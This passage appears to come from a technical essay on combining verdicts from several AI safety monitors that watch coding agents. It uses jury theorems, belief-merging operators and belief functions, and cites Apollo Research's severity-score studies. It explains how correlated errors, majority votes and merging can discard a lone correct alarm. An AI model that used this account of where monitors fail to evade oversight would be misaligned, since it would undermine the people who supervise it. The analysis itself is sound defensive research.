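If the second and third monitors copy the first, all three flag the same 50,850 actions, and the chance of danger stays at 1.8%. Even partial copying makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. If the second monitor copies the first on one action in ten and judges the rest independently, the chance of danger after two alarms is 10% instead of 24%. If it copies half the time, the chance is 3%.

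The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If two independent monitors raise an alarm, the chance of danger is 24%. If a third monitor does not, the chance falls to about 3%, although a majority vote would still block the action.

The false-alarm rate matters most here. Catching every dangerous action would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from real attacks. Even if the detector catches every attack, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records is enough to make a third of its alarms false. At one per 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms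 are real, and Axelsson expected security staff to ignore them all.

The rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If 1 action in 10 were dangerous, a single alarm from the same monitor would be right two-thirds of the time.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest argument that a group can find the truth by pooling verdicts is the Marquis de Condorcet's, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. Each member of a group votes for one of two answers, one of them correct. Suppose each member has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others, and p is greater than ½. Then the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group (for odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the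 time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

Each vote is like an independent coin toss that comes out correct with probability p, which is above one half. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p as the number of votes grows.

Condorcet's competence condition is too weak for rare dangers. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct 99.9% of the time but useless. The usual modern version of the theorem therefore requires members to be independent, and right more than half the time, in each state of the facts. The silent monitor fails the accuracy requirement because it is always wrong about dangerous actions. Monitors that flag 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones meet it.

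Even then, a majority alarm may not deserve belief. With three such monitors, the majority flags 97% of dangerous actions and only 0.7% of harmless ones, which is better than any one monitor on both counts. But danger is so rare that only 12% of the majority's alarms are correct. With five monitors, 46% of majority alarms would be correct, and with seven, 84%, if the monitors' errors were independent. Monitors that never exchange messages can still easily make correlated errors, for instance because they read the same misleading log.

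### From votes to sets of worlds

Condorcet's jury theorem covers votes between two answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin extended it to any finite number of answers, with the most popular one winning. The extended theorem holds even if a voter's chance of choosing the right answer is well below one half, as long as it exceeds the chance of choosing any particular wrong one.

Monitors do not usually name a single world. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (2010), allow each report to leave several worlds open. A first idea is to call a monitor reliable if the true world is usually among them, but a monitor that leaves every world open would then be perfectly reliable. So they compare two probabilities:

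- p is the probability that a report leaves the true world open.
- qⱼ is the probability that it leaves a particular false world ωⱼ open.

A monitor is reliable in this sense if p is greater than every qⱼ. Neither p nor any qⱼ has to be above or below one half. The theorem also requires the monitors to be independent given the true world, and homogeneous, meaning they all have the same p and the same qⱼ for each false world. Under these conditions, as monitors are added, the probability approaches 1 that more reports leave the true world open than leave any given false world open. The proof again uses the law of large numbers. The share of reports that leave the true world open settles near p, and each false world's share settles near its qⱼ, so the true world's share eventually exceeds the others.

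Everaere and colleagues turn this into a postulate called truth tracking. A merging operator satisfies it if, whenever the monitors meet these conditions, its probability of returning exactly the true world approaches 1 as the number of monitors grows. Only some IC operators satisfy it.

| Operator | Tracks the truth? |
|---|---|
| Drastic distance with sum or leximax | yes |
| Any distance with leximin | yes |
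| Hamming distance with sum | no |
| Hamming distance with leximax | no |

The first two rows hold because these operators rank highest the worlds that are consistent with the most reports. Hamming distance also counts near misses, which can favour a false world that lies between other popular answers. Suppose there was a leak, so w1 is true, and each of 100 monitors names one world. Each names w1 with probability 40%, w2 with probability 30% and w4 with probability 30%. The table shows the expected result.

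| World | Monitors naming it | Total Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| w1: a leak (true) | 40 | 150 |
| w2: data left, with authorisation | 30 | 110 |
| w3: no data left, no authorisation | 0 | 170 |
| w4: authorised, but no data left | 30 | 150 |

Counting reports gives w1. The sum of Hamming distances gives w2, because 70 monitors report that data left and 60 report that the transfer was authorised. More monitors of the same kind would only make this mistake more certain. Leximax also gives w2.

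The theorem is about very large groups, so Everaere and colleagues ran simulations to see how many agents are needed. They used drastic distance with the sum, and gave every false world the same probability q of being left open. With 128 possible worlds and p = 0.9, finding the true world nine times out of ten took 40 agents if q was 0.6, 230 if q was 0.8, and 800 if q was 0.85. The gap between p and q mattered more than whether both were high or low. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, fewer than 50 agents were enough to pick one world out of 1,024. Few companies run 40 monitors on one action, and fewer still run 40 independent ones.

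Monitors A, B and C do not fit the theorem, because each answers a different question. A's report on whether data left either leaves w1 and w2 both open or rules both out, so no number of monitors like A could tell them apart. The law of large numbers still helps if the group also contains many monitors like B. Suppose half the group reports on e, half on a, and each monitor is right with the same probability r, greater than ½. When w1 is true, a share r of the reports leaves it open, compared with one half for w2 and w3 and 1 − r for w4. The group can therefore identify the true world, although no member could do so alone.

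### Merging as maximum likelihood

A safety team has a handful of reports and cannot wait for the group of monitors to grow, so it asks which state of the world best explains the reports it already has. *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2020) studies merging as a way to answer this question.

They begin with a noise model, which describes how the facts produce reports. For each constraint μ and each world ω that satisfies it, the model gives the probability Pμ,ω(E) of receiving the profile E if ω is the true world. Every monitor knows μ, so no report leaves open a world that μ forbids. A merging operator is a maximum likelihood estimator for the model if

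Δμ(E) leaves open exactly the worlds ω for which Pμ,ω(E) is largest.

Maximum likelihood estimation is Bayes' rule without the base rate. If a monitor has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, a single alarm is 18 times as likely when the action is dangerous as when it is safe, so a maximum likelihood estimator returns "dangerous". But if about 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the chance of danger after that alarm is only 1.8%. Maximum likelihood and Bayes' rule are guaranteed to select the same world only when all the worlds are equally probable beforehand, so a company that merges reports about rare events has to add the base rate separately.

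Everaere and colleagues show that the IC postulates, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez defended as principles of rational merging, mostly follow from this aim. Any maximum likelihood estimator satisfies IC0, IC1, IC3, IC7 and IC8. The operator chooses only among worlds that satisfy the constraint μ (IC0), and at least one of finitely many worlds must have the highest likelihood (IC1). If a world makes the reports most likely among all those μ permits, it still does when a tighter constraint rules out some of the others (IC7 and IC8). IC3 holds because the likelihood depends on which worlds the reports allow, not on how they are worded.

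If the errors are also independent, the operator satisfies IC5 and IC6, the postulates that make agreement count as evidence. Independence makes the likelihood of two groups' combined reports the product of the groups' separate likelihoods. A world that maximises both likelihoods therefore maximises the product, and if any such world exists, only such worlds do. This justification for the postulates depends entirely on independence.

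The first result needs two assumptions that the definition of a noise model does not include. One is that the monitors are equally reliable. IC3 treats two profiles as equivalent if they differ only in which monitor made which report. Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, and they contradict each other. The most likely world agrees with A, so it changes if they swap reports, which violates IC3. The other assumption is that tightening the constraint μ does not change which of two worlds explains the reports better. IC7 and IC8 follow only if this holds, but the definition lets the probabilities depend on μ in any way.

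These results don't cover the postulates IC2 and IC4, and both could easily fail with real monitors. IC2 requires the operator to accept all the reports if they are consistent. Suppose A's log records unauthorised transfers more reliably than authorised ones. A's report that data left is then more likely in w1 than in w2, so a maximum likelihood estimator returns only w1, but IC2 requires it to return both w1 and w2.

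IC4 forbids favouring one of two conflicting reports. Suppose two monitors each flag 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones, and they disagree about an action. The probability that the first raises an alarm and the second doesn't is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 if the action is dangerous and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if it is harmless. The estimator therefore classes the action as dangerous, because these monitors raise false alarms less often than they miss dangers. (If only 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the chance that the alarm is right is about 0.2%.) IC4 is reasonable for merging the demands of a building's co-owners, but it suits evidence less well because evidence often favours one side.

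Everaere and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If an operator combines distances between worlds by leximax, by the sum, or by the sum of their kth powers, then for any choice of distance there is a noise model under which the operator is a maximum likelihood estimator. In this model, the monitors' errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every monitor. They conclude that anyone who wants the truth should prefer operators with such a model to operators without one.

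That is a weak recommendation, since the construction starts from the operator and makes reports less probable the further they are from the true world. Leximax with Hamming distance passes because one suitable noise model is enough here, but it fails truth tracking, which requires success under every pattern of errors that meets the conditions. The construction is more useful for working out what an operator assumes. Leximax corresponds to a very large k, where one large error is less probable than any number of small ones in the profile, so merging monitors by leximax assumes that they are never wildly wrong.

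### Two ways for monitors to err

Everaere and colleagues then start from the errors and look for the merging operator that matches them. In their first model, world swap noise, each monitor judges every permitted world separately and misclassifies it with probability p < ½. It leaves the true world open with probability 1 − p and each false world open with probability p. The maximum likelihood estimator for this noise is drastic distance with the sum, which selects the worlds that the most reports leave open.

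To see why, compare two worlds. A report that leaves both or neither open is equally likely whichever is true. A report that leaves only the first open is ((1 − p)/p)² times as likely if the first is true as if the second is, or 16 times for p = 0.2. In the leak example, w1, w2 and w3 are each open in two reports, while w4 is open only in C's. So w1, w2 and w3 tie, each with 16 times the likelihood of w4, and the estimator again returns e ∨ ¬a.

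Counting reports gives a vague report as much weight as a precise one. In *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) argue that people who list fewer possible answers usually know more. For example, a listener who identifies a spoken language as "Arabic or Hebrew" probably deserves more weight than one who adds Persian and Turkish. Allouche et al. prove which noise models justify giving more weight to shorter lists. Under one of these models, each report's weight is 1 divided by the number of answers it lists. On three image-labelling datasets, rules that favoured shorter lists beat plain counting.

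This weighting would settle the leak example. A and B each leave two worlds open, so their reports each get a weight of ½, while C leaves three open and gets ⅓. The total is 1 for w1, 5/6 for w2 and for w3, and ⅓ for w4, so the group would conclude that there was a leak. But C's report is broad only because three of the four worlds contain no leak, and C may have been quite sure of it. The size of a report measures uncertainty when the monitor can choose how many worlds to list, but C could not choose.

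The second model, atom swap noise, covers mistakes about individual atoms (basic yes-or-no facts), such as those a faulty sensor makes. A monitor's report allows the true world with probability p, a world that differs from it on one fact with probability p², a world that differs on two with probability p³, and so on. Everaere and colleagues state that merging by the sum of Hamming distances is the maximum likelihood estimator for this model.

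The proof has a gap, because it counts only the probability that each report contains its world nearest to the candidate. The likelihood of a report also depends on which other worlds it includes and which it excludes. C's report alone, {w2, w3, w4}, is a counterexample. All three worlds are at distance 0 from it, so the operator returns them all. But w2 and w3 each differ from w4 on one fact and from each other on two, so the report is most likely if w4 is true. With p = 0.6, it is 1.85 times as likely in w4 as in w2 or w3, and the true maximum likelihood estimator would return only w4.

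A simpler model does justify the operator exactly. Suppose each monitor gives a complete account of m facts and independently gets each fact wrong with the same probability r below ½. An account that differs from the true world on d facts then has probability rᵈ(1 − r)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. The likelihood of a world is the product of these probabilities over all the monitors, so it depends only on the total number of differences. Because r is below ½, the world with the smallest total has the highest likelihood.

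A monitor that is wrong about authorisation (a) will usually be wrong about the leak (h) too, so errors about a and h are not independent. This is another reason to measure distance on e and a alone and work out h afterwards, which is the choice that produced an alarm earlier.

Error rates can also supply the whole-number degrees that Lorini and Rozplokhas leave unexplained. Suppose a monitor answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong with probability r, whichever answer is true. Its report then multiplies the odds of the reported answer by (1 − r)/r, and the logarithm of this number is the weight to give the report. With logarithms to base 2, the degrees 3, 2 and 1 given to A, B and C correspond to error rates of 11%, 20% and 33%. The implausibilities of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for w1 to w4 then give likelihoods in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 1. If the four worlds were equally probable beforehand and the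 errors are independent, the chance of a leak is 16/29, or 55%, which fits the description "just barely believes".

In simulations, both operators that Everaere and colleagues recommend coped well with noise when the task was to find one world among 1,024. At the lower noise levels tested, the operators succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 30 reports, and they needed fewer reports with atom swap noise than with world swap noise. So the gap in the proof does not make Hamming distance a bad choice for sensors.

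All this assumes that someone knows roughly how monitors err. *Who's the Expert?* (2022) studies sources whose expertise is unknown at the start. In its example, the sources report on several patients in a hospital. The method forms beliefs about the patients and the sources' expertise together, so a report on one patient can change what to believe about another. A company could apply this to sessions in place of patients. If B's permission table turned out to be wrong in yesterday's session, the company has a reason to doubt it today.

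### When the evidence may overlap

Two monitors that read the same log provide overlapping evidence, and the amount of overlap is usually unknown. Methods for this case come from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A belief function distributes a mass of 1 over sets of worlds. If A's log supports e with strength 0.7, A puts mass 0.7 on {w1, w2} and the other 0.3 on the set of all four worlds, which rules none of them out. The degree of belief in a statement is the total mass on sets that imply it, so A's degree of belief is 0.7 in e and 0 in ¬e. A monitor with no information puts its whole mass on the set of all worlds. Belief functions can therefore distinguish a monitor that saw no danger from one that could not see, while a missing alarm is consistent with both.

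Dempster's rule combines two belief functions by multiplying their masses in pairs and assigning each product to the intersection of the two sets it came from. The rule discards any mass assigned to the empty set and scales the rest up to total 1. It assumes that the two bodies of evidence are distinct, so that no piece of evidence counts twice. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, points out that this assumption often fails, for example when two experts share some of their experience, and that the overlap is often almost impossible to describe mathematically.

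Denœux's alternative is the cautious rule, which is not a form of cautious distributed belief, although both ignore repetition. For reports like A's, the weight of doubt is the mass on the set of all worlds, which is 0.3 in A's case. When two reports support the same set of worlds, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights of doubt, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller one. More complicated belief functions have a weight for each set of worlds, and the cautious rule takes the smaller weight for each set. The rule requires every report to put some mass on the set of all worlds.

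Suppose a second network monitor, A′, also supports e with strength 0.7, and B supports ¬a with strength 0.6.

| Reports combined | Belief in | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | e: data left | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A and A′ | e: data left | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 | 0.70 |
| A and B | h: a harmful leak | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.42 |
| A, A′ and B | h: a harmful leak | 0.91 × 0.6 = 0.55 | 0.42 |

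Under the cautious rule, combining a report with itself leaves it unchanged, a property called idempotence. This is the right result if A′ reads the same log as A, in which case Dempster's rule has counted the log twice. The two rules give the same result for A and B, because those reports support different sets of worlds. The cautious rule therefore keeps the alarm that neither A nor B raised alone, but it also offers no protection if A and B share a fault, such as a wrong session number that makes both read the wrong records.

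However, the cautious rule also discounts real confirmation. If A′ reads an independent log on another machine, its report is new evidence and 0.91 is the better figure, but the rule still returns 0.70, and would do so even with a hundred independent logs. Similarly, in the alarm calculation, treating three independent alarms as one would mean acting on a 2% chance of danger when the real chance is 85%.

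What counts as "cautious" also depends on how we decide which of two belief functions is more informative, and there are several ways to do so. Denœux derives the cautious rule from a principle of least commitment, which chooses the least informative belief function among those at least as informative as both reports. He uses a strict ordering that always gives a unique answer. Destercke and Dubois (2011), in *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, agree that a rule for sources with unknown dependence should be idempotent but question this ordering. They give two belief functions that it cannot compare, even though one seems clearly more informative. Their own approach often yields many acceptable results, so they need a further criterion to choose one. Denœux also shows that for some complicated belief functions the cautious rule commits to more than simple multiplication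 does.

Denœux tested the trade-off on simulated data, with 5,000 objects in each of two classes and ten measurements per object. Nine of the measurements had a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 with one another, depending on the test. Dempster's rule, which multiplies, classified the objects better when the measurements were independent, and the cautious rule did better at both higher correlations. An intermediate rule fell between them in all three cases. A company could choose such a compromise for its own monitors, but to set it well, it would have to measure how often they make errors together.

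## Does the pooled result keep what each monitor reported?

A reviewer or a blocking program often receives only the pooled result. The pooling operator may already have dropped a monitor's finding, hidden a disagreement, or overridden an alarm that only one monitor raised. Operators differ in which of these losses they cause, so a company can choose which losses to accept and separately store whatever its operator leaves out.

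### Does the result imply every report?

When the reports are consistent with one another and with μ, every IC merging operator and all three kinds of distributed belief return a result that implies each report. Postulate IC2 guarantees this for merging. So when a company pools the two reports from A and B, the result implies both.

Once C reports ¬h, no consistent result can imply all three reports, because no permitted world makes all three true. Standard distributed belief still implies each report, but only because it then implies every statement, which Lindqvist calls explosion. Bold belief keeps each report without explosion. Every monitor with a consistent report belongs to some maximally consistent subgroup, so the group boldly believes each report on its own, but not the conjunction of all three.

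Cautious belief and merging keep only part of each report. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis use three measures of how well a result fits a member's report. A result passes the strict measure if it implies the report, and the lenient one if it is consistent with the report. The third measure is the share of the result's worlds in which the report is true. Merging A, B and C leaves w1, w2 and w3 open, and each report is true in two of them. So for each report, the merged result fails the strict measure, passes the lenient one and scores ⅔ on the third.

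If every report leaves a permitted world open, IC2 guarantees that the pooled result keeps that world, but the IC postulates don't guarantee that it keeps a statement all the monitors agree on. When one monitor reports w1 and another reports w4, both agree that exactly one of e and a is true. The sum of Hamming distances loses this statement because it rules out no worlds. Drastic distance preserves it because it keeps only w1 and w4.

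### Can a reader see that the monitors disagreed?

Merging A, B and C gives e ∨ ¬a, together with μ. A single monitor that reported e ∨ ¬a would have given the same result, as it would under cautious belief. A better distance measure could not solve this, because under IC2, merging a single report that satisfies μ returns that report. So whatever worlds an operator returns after a conflict, a single monitor that reported exactly those worlds would have produced the same output. To show the conflict, the operator has to return something in addition to the worlds.

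Distance-based operators already calculate the smallest total distance, which is 0 if the reports are consistent and above 0 if they conflict, but they leave it out of the result. It is 1 for A, B and C, and 0 for the single monitor. With drastic distance, it is also the number of reports that are false in each chosen world. Lorini and Rozplokhas define a degree of disagreement that does the same for weighted statements. Bold belief needs no extra number to show conflict. Two different maximally consistent subgroups never leave the same world open, so whenever the monitors conflict, the group boldly believes some statement and also its negation.

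Averaging scores also hides disagreement. In one of Apollo Research's cases, an agent saved a website token to a shared configuration file, correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. The reference severity was 2. Two Gemini models each gave the case a 1, three Claude models gave it a 2 or a 3, and three GPT models gave it a 5, a 7 and an 8. The average is 3.75, about what a reviewer would see if all eight judges had given it a 4. Reporting the highest and lowest scores beside the average would show the disagreement.

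### Does a lone alarm survive?

Suppose three monitors each give a complete account. One reports w1, a harmful leak, and the other two report w3, in which no data left and nobody authorised a transfer.

| World | Distance to the report of w1 | Distance to each report of w3 | Sum for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: data left without authorisation, a leak | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| w2: data left, with authorisation | 2 | 2 | 6 |
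| w3: no data left, no authorisation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| w4: authorised, but no data left | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The sum selects w3, so the group believes there was no leak, and the pooled result omits the alarm. Leximax, leximin and drastic distance give the same answer. Cautious distributed belief keeps both w1 and w3, so the group believes that nobody authorised a transfer, which all three monitors agree on, and leaves open whether there was a leak.

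Merging removes a false alarm if the lone monitor is wrong, but it removes the only evidence of the leak if that monitor was the only one with access to the network log. Cautious belief keeps the alarm open in both cases.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed et al., 2025) shows how a majority vote can discard correct objections from a minority of judges. The study asked 14 language models to judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected caught 30.9%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

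The lower threshold is an improvement, but it still misses more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so at these rates only about a third of the rejections would be correct. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to choose the threshold of four. Their judges are now old models, and bad programming advice differs from a dangerous action. Still, the result shows that when most judges tend to approve, a minority can be right often enough to be worth considering.

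Belief merging has a similar adjustable threshold. Everaere and colleagues define quota operators, which keep every permitted world that at least k reports leave open. If the reports are consistent, the operator accepts them all. In the example, both w1 and w3 remain with k = 1, but only w3 remains with k = 2. The four-vote rule amounts to a quota of four, plus the decision to reject feedback whenever "invalid" remains open.

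Quota operators fail IC1 because a high quota may rule out every world. For A, B and C, a quota of three rules out all four worlds, while a quota of one leaves them all open, so the company learns nothing beyond μ. But a monitor can never make the result fit its own view better by misreporting, on any of the three measures of fit. This could matter if a company trained its monitors to have their reports adopted.

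### Consensus and its price

*On Consensus in Belief Merging* (Schwind and Marquis, 2018) considers group members who will accept a pooled result only if it does not contradict them. In its example, three travellers are looking for the Gare Saint-Lazare, a Paris railway station. Alice believes it is in the north-west of the city centre. Bob believes it is in the south and more than half an hour from the airport. Charlie believes it is in the north and less than half an hour from the airport. Merging by the sum of Hamming distances gives "north and west", which is exactly what Alice reported and contradicts Bob's report.

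Their consensus condition rules this out:

(CO) If a report is consistent with μ, it must also be consistent with Δμ(E).

The consensus condition allows the merged result to leave a monitor's report undecided but not to overrule it. No operator can satisfy this condition together with IC2 and IC6, as the lone alarm example shows. It has one report of w1 and two of w3. When the report of w1 is merged with one report of w3, the consensus condition requires the result to keep both worlds. By IC2, merging the other report of w3 on its own gives w3. Because both results include w3, IC6 requires that merging all three reports leave only w3. But the consensus condition still requires the result to keep w1. Schwind and Marquis prove a similar clash with the majority postulate, under which enough copies of one report can always prevail and so overrule another monitor.

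IC2 lets A and B jointly raise an alarm that neither raised alone, so Schwind and Marquis keep it and give up IC6. This choice leads to weaker conclusions. If an operator satisfies the consensus condition, IC0 and IC8, then whenever the monitors conflict, its result is no stronger than what the group believes under cautious distributed belief. To draw stronger conclusions from the reports, a designer has to give up IC8 as well.

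One way to do this is with a Pareto operator, which discards a permitted world only if another permitted world is at least as close to every report and closer to at least one. With drastic distance, the result is the same as for cautious distributed belief, that either Bob is right or Alice and Charlie both are. With Hamming distance, the result is "west, and either north or more than half an hour away". The operator keeps "west" because nobody disputed it, even though only Alice reported it. Unlike the sum, it doesn't settle whether the station is in the north.

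Giving up IC8 also means that the company needs to keep the original reports, because it can no longer update a merged result just by deleting worlds. In the lone-alarm case, the Pareto operator with Hamming distance returns w1 and w3. Suppose the company then learns that data left or a transfer was authorised, which excludes w3. Deleting w3 from the old result leaves only the leak, w1. Merging the reports again with this information returns w1 and w4, because w3 was the only reason w4 had been left out.

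### Do strength and authorship survive?

In ordinary belief merging, reports have no strength, and the result does not show which monitor made which report. IC3 even requires the operator to ignore who made each report. If A had reported ¬a and B had reported e, the result would be the same, although a reviewer might trust the network monitor much less on permissions.

Graded distributed belief keeps strength only as a sum across monitors, so a pooled degree of 3 for e may come from one monitor with good evidence or from three with weak evidence. Lorini and Rozplokhas keep each monitor's own list in the model, and their language can express that a particular monitor believes e with degree at least 3. The company loses this information only if it stores the pooled list alone.

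Knowing which judge gave each verdict can be very useful for correcting bias. Jain and colleagues used the judges' separate records to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid feedback, with human labels for five of the feedback-writing models as a guide. They then estimated what share of each model's feedback is valid. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote rule. The method does not identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, but even this correction to the overall shares would be impossible if the company had stored only the majority's verdicts.

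### Severity scores and yes-or-no verdicts

An alarm's strength can also be lost before pooling begins, if each monitor returns only yes or no. In its July 2026 study of monitors for coding agents, Apollo Research gives three reasons for using severity scores from 1 to 10 instead. Reviewers who receive a large batch of finished sessions can start with the worst. Users can choose their own threshold rather than accept the one the builder of a yes-or-no monitor chose. Scores also give a more detailed signal for training a monitor.

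The study compared each model's scores with the reference scores using the average gap in points and rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of scores put the sessions in the same order. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single model, at 0.90. Averaging its scores with GPT-5.5's gave a correlation of 0.91 and an average gap of 0.85 points, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. These small gains are upper limits, because Apollo Research chose the best combinations and measured their gains on the same sessions.

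The study had no condition with yes-or-no verdicts, and Apollo Research postponed those results to a later publication. The study therefore shows that scores can rank sessions well, but not that they work better than verdicts. Language models produced the reference scores, which matched the researchers' own judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had the top severity of 10, so the study provides little evidence about how monitors score catastrophes.

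A score also depends on the monitor's instructions. In Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), three models scored 1,094 sessions with and without a guide to what each severity level means. Removing the guide increased the average gap from the reference scores by 0.084 points but hardly changed the ranking. Some increase was to be expected, because the same guide had helped to produce the reference scores. Still, if a company changes its guide, old and new scores may rank sessions alike but fall on different sides of a threshold. The company should store the guide's version with each score.

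*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of fine and coarse scales. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and the study compared their ratings with those of human volunteers. The average error per sentence, converted to a seven-point scale, was 0.44 points with fine scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and 0.55 with coarse ones (1 to 7 and −3 to 3). Detail may explain only part of this gap. Models using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity too high, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic".

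In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked the models to judge, yes or no, whether answers to hard questions were correct. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, rather than rejecting a correct one, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A yes-or-no verdict therefore also depends on a threshold, which the user can't see or change.

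*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges of AI agents' tool use that could answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Converting every 0.5 to a yes or no produced a ranking of the judges almost unrelated to the original one (correlation 0.03). However, the conversion always counted a 0.5 as the correct answer, which most helped the judges that often answered 0.5. The correlation is therefore a poor estimate of what would be lost by asking a real yes-or-no question. The result does show that judges differ widely in how often they are unsure, and a forced verdict would hide this difference.

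A company can always turn a stored score into a verdict, but it can't recover the score from the verdict. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor that scores each action from 1 to 10 and blocks those at or above a threshold the user can change. Reading a password file unnecessarily would score about 5, so the default threshold of 6 would allow it, but a bank could lower the threshold to 5 and block it. In Apollo Research's own test, the default settings caught 92.9% of actions with severity 8 to 10 and blocked none with severity 1 to 3. Those figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where the choice of threshold matters most.

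Severity measures how bad an action is, not how sure the monitor is. Watcher's score combines the two, because it also allows for harm that later steps would probably cause. A 5 might therefore mean a certain but moderate problem or a small chance of a disaster, so it would be a mistake to add up such scores as if they were degrees of belief. Reporting severity and confidence separately would avoid this problem.

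### Why lose anything at all?

The argument for merging is that a decision needs one answer. A program that controls an upload must either block it or let it through, and it cannot choose between these from "w1 or w3" alone. If the operator leaves the question open, some other rule has to settle it, perhaps one that nobody has examined as carefully as the IC postulates. On this view, merging is meant to lose information, just as an election result need not list every ballot.

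The company can answer this objection by storing the original reports (the profile) beside the merged result. Suppose it merges the lone alarm, which reports w1, with two reports of w3. It keeps only the result, w3, and later learns that data did leave, which rules out w3 and w4. Both w1 and w2 differ from w3 on two facts, so the stored result gives no reason to prefer a leak to an authorised transfer. With the original reports, the company can merge again under μ ∧ e. The summed distances are 4 for w1 and 6 for w2, so the merged result is now w1, a leak.

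Storing the reports does not help with a decision that nobody can reverse. Apollo Research argues that a monitor has to block transfers of private data to the public internet in real time, because they are so hard to undo. If the program let the upload through because the merged result was w3, the company could use the stored alarm to explain the mistake only after the data had gone. A company could merge reports for its records but block an irreversible action whenever cautious belief does not rule out a leak, though this would cause more false alarms.

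The table compares the operators on all four tests. "Lone alarm" refers to one report of w1 against two of w3.

| Operator | Implies every report when they conflict? | Shows the conflict? | Lone alarm | Strength and authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distributed belief | Yes, along with every other statement | Yes, by collapsing | Lost in the collapse | Neither |
| Cautious distributed belief | No, but contradicts none | No | Stays open | Neither |
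| Bold distributed belief | Yes, but only one at a time | Yes | Believed, and so is its negation | No strength; reviewers can look up the supporting subgroup |
| Merging by sum (Hamming or drastic distance) | No, and may contradict some | Only with the smallest total distance | Lost | Neither |
| Pareto merging | No, but contradicts none | No | Stays open | Neither |
| Quota of k reports | No, and may contradict some if k is above 1 | No | Open if k = 1, lost if k = 2 | Neither |
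| Graded distributed belief | No, gives up those with the least total weight | Yes, as a degree of disagreement | Lost unless its degree at least equals the other two combined | Strength; authorship only in the members' own lists |

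## When a monitor contradicts itself or the shared rule is wrong

So far, we have assumed that each report is internally consistent, that the constraint μ is true, and that all the monitors answer the same question about the same moment. With AI monitors, any of these assumptions can fail.

### Reports that no possible world makes true

A language model that reads a long session may write early in its report that data left the company and later that no data did. Suppose C does this and also reports ¬h as before. Its belief base is then {¬h, e, ¬e}, and the set of worlds consistent with its report is empty.

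Distance-based merging cannot use a report that contradicts itself, because no world satisfies the report and so there is no world to measure a distance to. The theory therefore normally requires every report to be consistent. *Belief Base Rationalization for Propositional Merging* (Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind, 2011) instead sets the distance from every world to a contradictory report to 0, so the report does not affect the merged result.

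Cautious and bold distributed belief also exclude C. Every subgroup that includes C is inconsistent, so C belongs to none of the maximally consistent subgroups. If every monitor contradicts itself, there are no consistent subgroups, and the group cautiously believes everything and boldly believes nothing, not even statements that are true in all worlds. Under standard distributed belief, the group believes everything as soon as one member contradicts itself.

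Dropping C changes the verdict. With a consistent C, the leak was undecided, but A and B alone imply that there was one. Because C contradicted itself about whether data left, its separate judgement that there was no leak is also discarded, and the pooled result does not show that C reported anything. If C had been the only monitor to raise an alarm, that alarm would have been lost too.

*DA2 merging operators* (Konieczny, Lang and Marquis, 2004) presents a family of operators designed for such cases. DA2 stands for distance-based merging with two aggregation steps. The first step measures a world's distance to each statement in a monitor's report and combines these distances into one number. The second step combines the numbers from all the monitors. The table uses drastic distance, so each cell is 1 if the statement is false in that world and 0 if it is true. Both steps combine values by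 adding them.

| World | A: e | B: ¬a | C: ¬h | C: e | C: ¬e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: a leak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| w2: data left, with authorisation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| w3: no data left, no authorisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| w4: authorised, but no data left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

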